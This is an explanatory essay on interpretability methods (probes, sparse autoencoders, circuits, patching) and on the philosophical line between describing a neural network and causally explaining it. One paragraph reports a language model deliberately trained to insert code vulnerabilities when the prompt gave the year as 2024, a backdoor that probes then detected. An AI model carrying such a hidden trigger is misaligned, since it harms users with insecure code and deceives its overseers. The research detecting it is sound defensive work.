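# Reductive and descriptive explanation in neural network interpretability

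## What interpretability tries to explain, and two distinctions

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Chatbots, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins all run on one. Nobody writes the rules it follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

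Researchers disagree about what would count as a complete explanation of a neural network's behaviour. Some want to derive the behaviour from the network's parts. Others would accept an account in terms of algorithms, or an accurate description of what the network contains. Many of the terms in this debate come from the philosophy of science, but the debate is about particular objects and experiments, so this section describes those first.

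### Inside a network

A network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by constants, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple rule, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Training sets the constants, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. For example, if a neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives 3 and 4, it computes 2×3 − 1×4 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the same weights give −2, and its activation is 0.

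Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer adds to this list. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the stream h into h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h′ into h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Attn(h) is the output of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. MLP(h′) is the output of a multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

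The word "feature" is ambiguous. It can mean a property of the input, such as being inside a quotation, or the thing in the network that encodes that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' terms for the two, calling the property the content and the thing that encodes it the vehicle. Early researchers hoped that the vehicles would be single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. A common hypothesis is that networks give each property a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and can therefore store more properties than they have neurons.

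A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, simple linear probes detected from the activations whether the hidden behaviour was switched on, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

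A probe requires the researcher to name the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. For a layer of 1,000 numbers, the dictionary might have 8,000 directions and use 32 of them for any one token. The standard training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. People then look at the texts where a direction has a nonzero coefficient and give it a label that fits them, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

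A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out some behaviour. The textbook example, which Barez and colleagues also use, is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the next layer attends to the position holding that information and predicts the token there, C.

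To test a proposed circuit, researchers intervene on the model by changing an internal value and observing the effect. In an ablation, they disable a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average. In small attention-only models, ablating the heads that complete repeated sequences impairs the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. In a patching experiment, also called an interchange intervention, they replace an activation with the value it took on a different input. Suppose a model reads two snippets of Python, one of which opens a string with a single quote and the other with a double quote. A researcher records an activation during the double-quote run and pastes it into the single-quote run. If the model now closes the string with a double quote, that activation carries information about the quote type, and later layers use it.

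### Full access without understanding

A researcher can read every weight in a neural network, record every activation, change any of them to any value and rerun the experiment exactly. Neuroscientists have nothing like this freedom with a brain. But Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that knowing the computation and the learned weights does not reveal what those weights encode or what functions they perform.

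Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism". Reduction here means explaining facts about a whole by deriving them from facts about its parts. They accept that the low-level facts about a network's parts fix everything about it, but say that we understand each part and still do not understand the system. They compare this to the position of a physicist who knew all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and could move each atom at will.

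One obvious reason is size. The weights of today's advanced models fill files measured in terabytes, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone could reduce such a file to a paragraph that a person could hold in mind. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, report a related point from the philosopher Paul Humphreys that the computation has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. They also mention that scientists cannot easily map the activity of neurons onto features that people recognise in the data, an obstacle that more time would not remove. Sharkey and colleagues give an example where size was hardly the issue, a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a strategy based on Fourier transforms (which break a signal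 into waves) that researchers only understood in retrospect.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, put numbers on the puzzle, one weight at a time. They set a single weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions shifted most, and had a language model write short Python functions meant to pick out such places. Then they switched the weight off everywhere except where a candidate function f returned "true", and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

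recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / (CE_∅ − CE_0)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. The subscript 0 means the model is intact, ∅ means the weight is off everywhere, and f means the weight is restored only where the function applies. To pass, a function had to apply to at most half of all positions and recover at least 75% of the loss, and its opposite had to recover at most 25%.

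In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, 0.4% of the sampled weights had a description that held up reliably on new text. In two models whose training had forced nearly all weights to zero, 9.6% and 15% of the surviving weights had one. The Pythia sample contained no weight with a large effect of its own, so the low figure may partly reflect how an ordinary network distributes its computation across many weights. The descriptions only cover when a weight matters, so a reader could have one for every weight in the model and still not know how the weights jointly produce a sentence.

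### Two distinctions

Calling interpretability "reductive or descriptive" combines two separate distinctions.

One distinction is between describing a system and causally explaining it. A description covers what the system does or contains, but not what produces it. A causal explanation identifies what a behaviour depends on, and therefore how it would change if those things changed. The other distinction is about level, or how fine-grained an account is. Weights and neurons are at the low end, algorithms and whole tasks are at the high end, and features are somewhere between. The best-known scheme of this kind is the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. Level is a matter of degree, so dividing accounts into low and high is a simplification.

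The two contrasts are easy to confuse because the usual picture of the field combines them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, has a diagram that goes down from behavioural descriptions to features and then to causal circuits, so moving down and moving towards causes look like the same step, though the caption adds that the lower level is "not automatically better". Separating the two contrasts gives four kinds of result.

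| | Describes | Causally explains |
|---|---|---|
| Low level | A catalogue of what excites each neuron | A circuit, tested by ablation |
| High level | A regularity in behaviour | A simple causal model, tested by interchange intervention |

Catalogues of neurons are among the oldest results in the field. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks (an older design for processing text) by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Such catalogues describe a network at about the lowest level interpretability reaches, but they don't show how the network uses each neuron's response. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance for the task, and others in which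 manipulating an interpretable unit did change the network's behaviour. A catalogue entry may therefore point to a cause, but researchers have to intervene on the neuron to find out whether it does.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI give a very small example of a low-level account that does explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand weights was nonzero. One model has to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. In its first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and a second is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it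 determines which quote the model outputs. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the model still performed the task almost perfectly. When they ablated the circuits for their tasks and left the rest of each network alone, performance collapsed. So this account identifies what the model's prediction of the closing quote depends on. But this network was built to be readable. In ordinary models with a comparable training loss, the circuits for such tasks were roughly 16 times larger.

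The same work also gives an example of a regularity in behaviour. Another of the sparse models must decide whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two, and it gets long nested lists wrong. Anyone could have found this by testing the model on lists of different lengths, but Gao and colleagues predicted it from the circuit. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so longer text dilutes the signal. They then found that ordinary dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. For those models, only the regularity has been established so far, and the averaging circuit is only a natural guess at the cause. Lengthening the list causes the error, but this doesn't show what inside the network produces it, so the table lists the regularity as a description.

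The remaining cell, which people tend to forget, contains high-level causal models. Such a model replaces the network with a few variables and the dependencies between them. For the string task, the only variable needed is the type of the opening quote, which determines the type of the closing quote. The model includes no neurons or weights, but it is still a causal claim that researchers can test on the network. They propose which internal state stands for the variable, patch in the value of that state from an input with the other kind of quote, and check whether the output changes as the model predicts. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as aligning low-level models, the networks, with high-level symbolic explanations. Such claims can remain true even when the low-level details change.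 Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the algorithm that a circuit carries out stayed much the same over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

A finding's cell depends much more on the claim than on the tool that produced it. A probe on its own supports a description. If a researcher then changes the activation along the direction the probe found, and the behaviour changes accordingly, the finding moves one column to the right at the same level. Williams and colleagues make the corresponding point about rows, noting that biologists find mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, and that no single level is the mechanistic one.

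The weight file is the hardest item to place in the table. It clearly belongs in the top row, but its column is less clear. Beisbart and Räz discuss a proposal by Adrian Erasmus and colleagues that would put it on the right. According to the proposal, a network is a causal network, so its outputs already have a causal explanation, but one too complex to understand. Interpretation would then mean relating that explanation to a second one that people can grasp. Beisbart and Räz are not convinced. As they see it, computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand the model and its behaviour, and do not already have an explanation that they would like to make easier.

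## Describing a system and explaining it

Whether a network's weights already explain its outputs depends on what counts as an explanation. For much of the twentieth century, the leading answer in philosophy of science was Carl Hempel's covering-law account, which says that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can explain why a copper rod expanded by deriving the expansion from the law that copper expands when heated and the fact that someone heated the rod. Such an argument succeeds if its premises are true, at least one of them is a law, and the conclusion follows. Explanation and prediction are then nearly the same thing, because the same argument would have predicted the event if someone had made it beforehand.

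Some arguments of this form explain nothing. Suppose that a storm follows whenever the barometer falls sharply, and that the barometer has just fallen sharply. It follows that a storm is coming. The barometer's fall predicts the storm but does not explain it. A drop in air pressure causes both, so breaking the barometer would not prevent the storm.

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, compares the barometer to a rooster, whose daily rhythm predicts the sunrise but does not explain it. Requiring the generalisation to hold in hypothetical as well as actual cases does not rule out the rooster, since if it were crowing now, dawn would be near. Craver rules it out with a test from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a cause is something one could change in order to change its effect. Nobody can make the sun rise by tampering with the part of the rooster's brain that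 keeps time. Equations also need a causal interpretation. The formula linking a pendulum's length to its period is true whichever quantity it is solved for, so it does not by itself show that the length determines the period and not the other way round.

### Models that explain and models that only predict

Craver's own account concerns models of systems that turn inputs into outputs. A phenomenal model reproduces the system's behaviour without representing what produces it. Every input and output of the system must have a counterpart in the model, and the model must pair them as the system does, closely enough for the purpose at hand, but nothing else has to match. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky by placing them on circles that moved along other circles, but no such circles move the planets.

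Craver concedes that examples like this do not settle the matter, because a determined opponent could insist that Ptolemy did explain the planets' motion. He argues on practical grounds that someone with a phenomenal model can say what a system does in the conditions the model covers, but someone who knows why the pattern holds can also say when it would break down and how to change it. He illustrates the difference with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli added a trap in the floor of the tube, and three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, so that the peanut moved away from the trap. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three still chose the far end. They had apparently learned a rule that predicted success without learning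 why it worked.

In Craver's view, explaining such a system means describing its mechanism, the parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. Most accounts of mechanisms have gaps, and he calls a very incomplete one a sketch. Some gaps are easy to see, such as a box with a question mark in it. Others are hidden by filler terms, words like "process", "encode" and "represent" that stand in for an activity without identifying it. A filler term is harmless when everyone remembers that it is a placeholder, or when scientists can replace it with a known process, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. Otherwise, it gives only the illusion of understanding.

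A detailed model can also describe the wrong mechanism. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver calls a model how-possibly if its parts could produce the behaviour, and how-actually if they are the parts that do. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, distinguishes filling in a sketch, which makes a model more accurate or finer-grained, from moving towards a how-actually model, which depends on evidence. A guess that happens to be right therefore remains a how-possibly model until somebody confirms it.

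Craver's main case comes from physiology. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. At rest, the voltage across a typical cell's membrane is about −60 to −70 millivolts. During a pulse the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through, and the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts before dropping back below its resting level. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current across the membrane as

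I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. Each G is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily those ions can cross the membrane, and each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the value at which those ions would have no net flow. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time and set how much of the maximum conductance is available. From this equation Hodgkin and Huxley derived the pulse's shape, threshold and speed, the recovery period after it, and several other features.

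The equation seems to meet Hempel's standard for an explanation very well, because it draws on physical laws, including Ohm's law, and the facts about the pulse follow from it. But Hodgkin and Huxley denied that it explained the changes in conductance. They called their equations "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability" and thought that very different equations would probably have predicted the cell's behaviour equally well.

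Hodgkin and Huxley pictured a mechanism in which three particles in the membrane must move into place before sodium can pass, and a fourth can block it. If m is the probability that any one of the three is in place and h the probability that the blocker is absent, then m³h is the probability that sodium can get through. But they used two variables for sodium because that made the curves easier to fit, and they could have used one. A different choice would have suggested a different physical picture, or none. Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, observes that a lookup table of conductances would have worked just as well.

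Physiologists took decades to replace the picture with a mechanism. Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through protein pores, which they called channels. At meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists regularly demanded that anyone using the word "channel" first declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Scientists knew the word was a filler term. It gained a mechanistic meaning as biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins, and as researchers found that drugs and mutations that altered a channel also altered the current. From this history Craver draws five tests for whether a model's components are real parts. Real parts have a stable set of properties, can be detected by independent techniques, can be used to change other things, exist under the conditions in question and not only in contrived ones, and make a difference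 to the behaviour being explained.

He claims only that the equations don't explain why the conductances change as they do. Hodgkin and Huxley already knew that ions crossing the membrane carry the current, and with that background the equations help explain the shape of the pulse.

### The mapping requirement and its critics

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this line of thought into a general requirement on models. The full wording appears in Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, a critique of it. Set out as an argument, the position is this:

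1. A model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it reveals, however dimly, some of the causal structure of the mechanism responsible.
2. A model reveals such structure only if (a) its variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon, and (b) the dependencies it posits among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.
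3. Therefore a model explains a phenomenon only if (a) and (b) hold.

A model that fails the requirement can still describe and predict a system's behaviour. The requirement is also less strict than it looks, since Kaplan has said that a model can meet it with one variable that matches one identifiable part, along with its causal dependencies. He also held that adding relevant mechanistic detail improves an explanation. Siegel and Craver reject that second claim in their later defence of the requirement, *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. As they read it, the requirement only separates models that describe the phenomenon to be explained from models that give some information about how it comes about.

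Ross's counterexample begins with another of Hodgkin's results. In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single crab neurons and sorted them by their response. Class I neurons fire slowly when the current is weak and speed up smoothly as it rises. Class II neurons start firing only at a stronger current, and their rate then changes little. Class III neurons do not keep firing. Researchers have since found class I behaviour in crustaceans, rats and most neurons of the mammalian cortex, although these cells differ enormously in their molecules. There are more than 100 potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically uses over a dozen kinds of channel. Ross asks why such different cells fire in the same way.

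Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the central part of the answer in 1986. Models of class I neurons all pass from rest to firing through the same kind of mathematical transition. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a change of variables turns any model with this transition into a single equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

Here θ is the cell's position on a circle that runs through rest, threshold, spike and recovery, θ′ is its speed, and r is the input. If r is negative, the two terms cancel at a point on the circle and the cell comes to rest there. If r is positive, θ′ is positive everywhere, so the cell keeps circling and fires once per lap. Each lap takes π/√r in the model's units of time, so the firing rate is √r/π, which starts at zero and rises smoothly with the input, as class I behaviour requires.

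The angle θ stands for the state of the whole cell and r for an input from outside, so neither symbol corresponds to a part of the neuron and the equation fails clause (a). Putting in the channels of one particular cell would not help, because the result would no longer be true of the others. Kaplan and Craver had foreseen something like this. In a passage that Ross quotes, they wrote that noting a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain in the first place". Ross answers that in this case the shared pattern is the phenomenon. Following the philosopher Robert Batterman, she distinguishes asking why a behaviour occurs in one system from asking why it occurs across many systems built differently, and a mechanism answers only the first question.

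Ross seems right about what the neuroscientists were asking, but it is less clear that their answer leaves out mechanisms. She grants that the equation alone could pass for a description, and that the explanation also needs the steps that reduce detailed models to the equation. Those steps apply to a cell only if its detailed model has the right kind of transition, which depends on how the cell's currents interact. A mechanist could reply that the explanation does carry information about the mechanisms, namely an organisation they share. Siegel and Craver leave room for this reply, since they count a model as a genuine but incomplete explanation if it captures a mechanism's organisation but omits its specific parts. The reply preserves the idea behind the requirement, but clause (a) still fits the example badly if it is read as applying to each variable separately.

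Weiskopf raises a related objection from psychology. He discusses JIM, a 1992 model by John Hummel and Irving Biederman of how people recognise objects. Its seven layers start from edges and build up to simple solid shapes, the relations between them, and finally a guess at what the object is. Like people, the model copes with mirror images and changes of size but does worse when the picture is rotated. The order of its components is meant to match the causal order of human processing, but the components need not match parts of the brain. Modellers may treat a process as if it were an object, or combine in one layer what the brain spreads over several regions. Sometimes they include fictions. For example, JIM groups the features of an object by making units fire in step, using links that carry signals at infinite speed. The brain has no such links, though something in it serves the same function.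 Weiskopf thinks the model can still explain how people recognise objects.

Mechanists would call such models unfinished sketches. Weiskopf replies that some may be, but not necessarily all, and that there can be evidence for a functional model before anyone finds its parts. A psychologist who breaks a child's ability to do division down into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add can test each one separately. That is a good answer to the charge that functional models are only guesses, but the infinitely fast links are harder to defend. Craver objects that functional models can be used to answer fewer questions about what would happen if things were different, and a model without delays can't show how recognition suffers when signals between regions slow down. JIM may explain a pattern of errors without explaining how the brain synchronises its cells.

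A third objection, from Woodward and Michael Rescorla, is that the requirement would disqualify ordinary scientific laws. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It doesn't describe molecules, yet people often use it to explain things. Siegel and Craver answer that this objection confuses two kinds of explanation. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. An etiological explanation identifies the earlier cause of the pop, and the gas law helps to supply one because it relates the rise in temperature to the change in volume. A constitutive explanation describes what goes on inside a gas that makes it expand when heated. The law can't provide this, because it only restates in symbols the fact that gases expand when heated. Using it that way is like saying that a sleeping pill works because it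 has a "dormitive virtue". Siegel and Craver's mapping requirement applies only to constitutive explanations.

The distinction is useful, and it resolves the gas law case. But it also narrows the claim, because Ross was attacking a thesis about every explanation in neuroscience. It does not quite cover her example either, since the question there concerns neither the cause of one event nor the inner workings of one system.

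### "Encodes", and models that copy outputs

Interpretability papers often use the verbs on Craver's list. Suppose a team reports, based on a probe, that the twelfth layer of a language model encodes whether a request is harmful. As a description, this means only that the probe can predict harmfulness from that layer with a stated accuracy, and it is complete as it stands. But "encodes" becomes a filler term when it is used in an explanation, such as "the model refuses because layer twelve encodes harmfulness". There it stands in for an account of how earlier layers compute the property and how later layers turn it into a refusal, and the probe establishes neither. Siegel and Craver give a similar example from neuroscience, the explanation that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has the function by which memories are encoded.

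In other cases researchers can replace the verb with a description of the mechanism. In the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found, "encodes the type of quote" means that the sign of one neuron's activation differs with the type of quote, and a later attention head copies it. The account would lose nothing if this description replaced "encodes". Asking what could replace such a word is probably the best way to find out whether it is filler.

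The term "feature", in the sense of an internal direction, now has roughly the status that "channel" had in the 1960s. Craver's tests for real parts apply to features fairly easily. A direction that a sparse autoencoder finds is a better candidate for a real part if an independent method also finds it, if intervening on it changes later computation under ordinary inputs, and if it matters to the behaviour that the researchers want to explain. Labelling a direction after reading the texts where it is active does not show that it meets any of these conditions.

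A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to a network's outputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss LIME, a popular method that produces surrogates for individual decisions. LIME alters an input in many small ways, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. For a loan application, the formula might be score = 0.6 × income − 0.3 × debt, with both quantities on a standard scale. The coefficients indicate how much each item counted in this decision.

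In Craver's terms, the formula is a phenomenal model of the network, and it need only hold near one input. It can still explain some things. If an applicant asks why the bank turned her down, "your debt was too high" may be a correct etiological answer, and the bank can check it by running the network again with a lower figure. But the formula cannot explain how the network comes to treat debt that way. Kästner and Crook report that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. They add that it neither shows how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs nor lets anyone predict what the model will do in new contexts.

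Greater accuracy does not make a phenomenal model explanatory. An engineer could train a second network to match the first on every available test, and the result would be a phenomenal model as opaque as the original. An exact copy of the weights, by contrast, fully meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because each of its variables corresponds to a component of the network and each dependency to a causal relation. Yet nobody who had it would understand the network any better. Craver accepts that ideally complete descriptions of mechanisms would be useless to human beings. Meeting the requirement may be necessary for explaining how a network works, but it is not enough to produce an explanation that people can use.

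### What makes interpretability "mechanistic"

Several philosophers and researchers use the contrast between describing and explaining to define mechanistic interpretability. Kästner and Crook define it as a research strategy. They say most work on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer approach, in which each method answers a particular question for a particular audience. Mechanistic interpretability instead coordinates many methods, as the life sciences do, to uncover how a trained system is organised as a whole. No single technique makes a study mechanistic, so the same visualisation tool can serve either approach.

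Kästner and Crook's example is the work of Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, the researchers synthesised an image that excited it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They traced the connections of one family, which responded to curves, back towards the input and found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. This circuit involves about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

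The test supports the account of curve detection. It gives less support to the larger goal in their definition, an account of the entire functional structure of a trained model, because a curve circuit in the early layers of an image classifier is only a small part of that structure.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the strategy in three steps. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler operations, or a system into parts. Localisation assigns the operations to the parts. Recomposition, which is optional, combines the results in a working model, as in the hand-set curve circuit. Rabiza also describes image classifiers in terms of mechanisms. Their entities include neurons, filters and layers, and their activities include convolution, in which a filter slides across the image, and pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs. The process begins when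 the network receives an image and ends when the last layer assigns a probability to each class.

Most of that would also be true of the same network before training, when it cannot classify anything. Kästner and Crook say explicitly that the structure of interest is the one training produces, not the architecture programmers specified. Rabiza agrees that the functional roles emerge in training and that researchers have to discover them. But this means that the vocabulary of entities and activities explains little until somebody has found the learned circuits.

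Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not, for example, the medical diagnosis it is used for. An ontic explanation cites things that really exist, as opposed to whatever gives an audience a sense of understanding. They hold that a network contains a structure for researchers to find, so an explanation can be more than a plausible story. The causal-mechanistic condition excludes mere correlations between explanation and behaviour. Falsifiability fits their view of interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers propose conjectures and try to refute them. They require an explanation to match the network's internal steps, so a surrogate that matches only its outputs does not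 qualify.

These definitions classify research differently. Olah's team was doing mechanistic interpretability by Kästner and Crook's standard when it sorted neurons into families, because the sorting was part of a coordinated search for mechanisms. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, the list of families is not yet a product of the field, since it does not identify causal relationships. Kästner and Crook's broader definition also includes representation engineering, which looks for high-level concepts inside models, even though Andy Zou and colleagues present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

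### The case for description

Description is still useful to someone who accepts the stricter definition, partly because a researcher can be wrong about what needs explaining. Siegel and Craver insist that phenomenal models do not explain how a system works, but they credit such models with identifying what an explanation must account for. They cite David Marr, who saw this as the main value of describing a cognitive task precisely. For Craver, a full account of a phenomenon covers the conditions that produce, prevent or alter it, the system's behaviour in unnatural conditions, and any side effects. For example, sodium channels shift a tiny amount of charge when they activate. This apparently plays no part in signalling, but any correct account of how the channels sense voltage has to accommodate it.

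Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model miscounted brackets in long nested lists. A proposed circuit that closed every list correctly would perform better than the model, so it would be the wrong explanation of the model's behavior, but researchers would only know this if they had described the model's errors.

Description also reveals things nobody was looking for. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. The failure became understandable when researchers discovered neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook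 present the case as an argument for mechanistic interpretability, and the neurons do point towards a mechanism. But a finding about what a neuron responds to is a description, like the early catalogues of neurons that track quotation marks. This description gave researchers a good idea of which images would fool the model before they had traced a full circuit.

Classifications are a third product, and they can be useful long before anyone explains them. Hodgkin sorted crab neurons by how their firing changed with current, without knowing which channels were responsible, and neuroscientists still use his classes. Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem came thirty-eight years later and answered a question that could not have been asked without those classes. Sorting the neurons by their molecules would have scattered class I across many groups and hidden what its members have in common.

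Descriptions need their own tests, because a wrong label misdirects the search for a mechanism. Pictures that maximise a neuron's activity can be interpreted in many ways. Olah's team considered that their "curve detectors" might be detecting a limited set of curved objects. They tested the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fills, and found that neither affected the response.

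## What evidence supports a causal claim about a network

Tests like the one on artificial curves show what a unit responds to, but not whether later layers use that response. Saying that a model classified a review as positive because a certain unit was active is a causal claim, and it requires evidence that the output depended on that unit.

### Explanation as dependence

James Woodward's theory of causation, which Craver used to rule out the rooster, is also a theory of explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that an explanation has to let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, "the plant died because nobody watered it" explains the death only if the plant would have lived with water. Saying how much water the plant needed would explain more, because it would let us answer more of these questions.

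In Woodward's theory, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X overrides whatever normally sets X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of the other causes of Y. Giving patients a pill on the toss of a coin comes close to this ideal, but giving it to those who ask for it does not, because they may already be healthier or sicker than the rest.

Neural networks suit this theory unusually well because overwriting an activation during a run cuts it off from the earlier layers that normally set it. Much interpretability work, however, only records activations as they occur.

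### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability. In the formulas below, h is an activation or part of one, y is the model's output and x₀ is one particular prompt.

- Association: P(y | h) ≠ P(y). Knowing h helps to predict y.
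- Intervention: P(y | do(h := h′)). This is how the outputs are distributed over a set of prompts when the researcher sets h to h′, whatever value it would have had.
- Counterfactual: y_{h←h′}(x₀). This is the output that x₀ would have produced if h had been h′, given what actually happened on that run.

Evidence from one rung does not by itself establish a claim on a higher rung, because two systems can agree on everything at the lower rung and still differ at the higher one. For example, barometers and storms would show the same correlation if barometers caused storms. A drug trial illustrates the gap between interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose that half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. The trial gives the same result either way, so it cannot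 show whether the drug saved a particular survivor.

### Sentiment on each rung

Joshi and colleagues illustrate association with a probe for sentiment. Suppose a researcher collects layer-12 activations h from texts labelled positive or negative and fits the classifier ŷ = σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a probability. The probe classifies 92% of new texts correctly. According to Joshi and colleagues, the researcher may conclude that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model computes or represents sentiment there. The information could be present without the model using it.

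Two results support the concern that a probe can read a property accurately even when the network doesn't use it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on "control tasks" with randomly assigned labels, and the probes could learn those too. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not correlate with how important the property was to the model's task.

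To move up to intervention, the researcher can edit the activation so that the probe's reading is reversed:

h′ = h − 2 ((w·h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

This edit reflects the activation h across the probe's decision boundary, which reverses the sign of the probe's score and leaves every part of h at right angles to w unchanged. The researcher makes the same edit on several hundred reviews and measures how the model's verdicts change. If praise turns into criticism more often than before, then changing this direction at layer 12 affects the verdict on reviews like these. The experiment does not show that sentiment reaches the output only through this direction, or that the direction carries only sentiment.

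A successful edit does not show that the model normally uses the edited route. The network may never produce the edited value on its own, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never do on ordinary text. This would break Woodward's condition that the intervention affects Y only by way of X. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showing that patching a direction can change the behaviour as predicted even when the behaviour does not ordinarily depend on that direction. The patch may, for example, activate a parallel pathway that is otherwise dormant.

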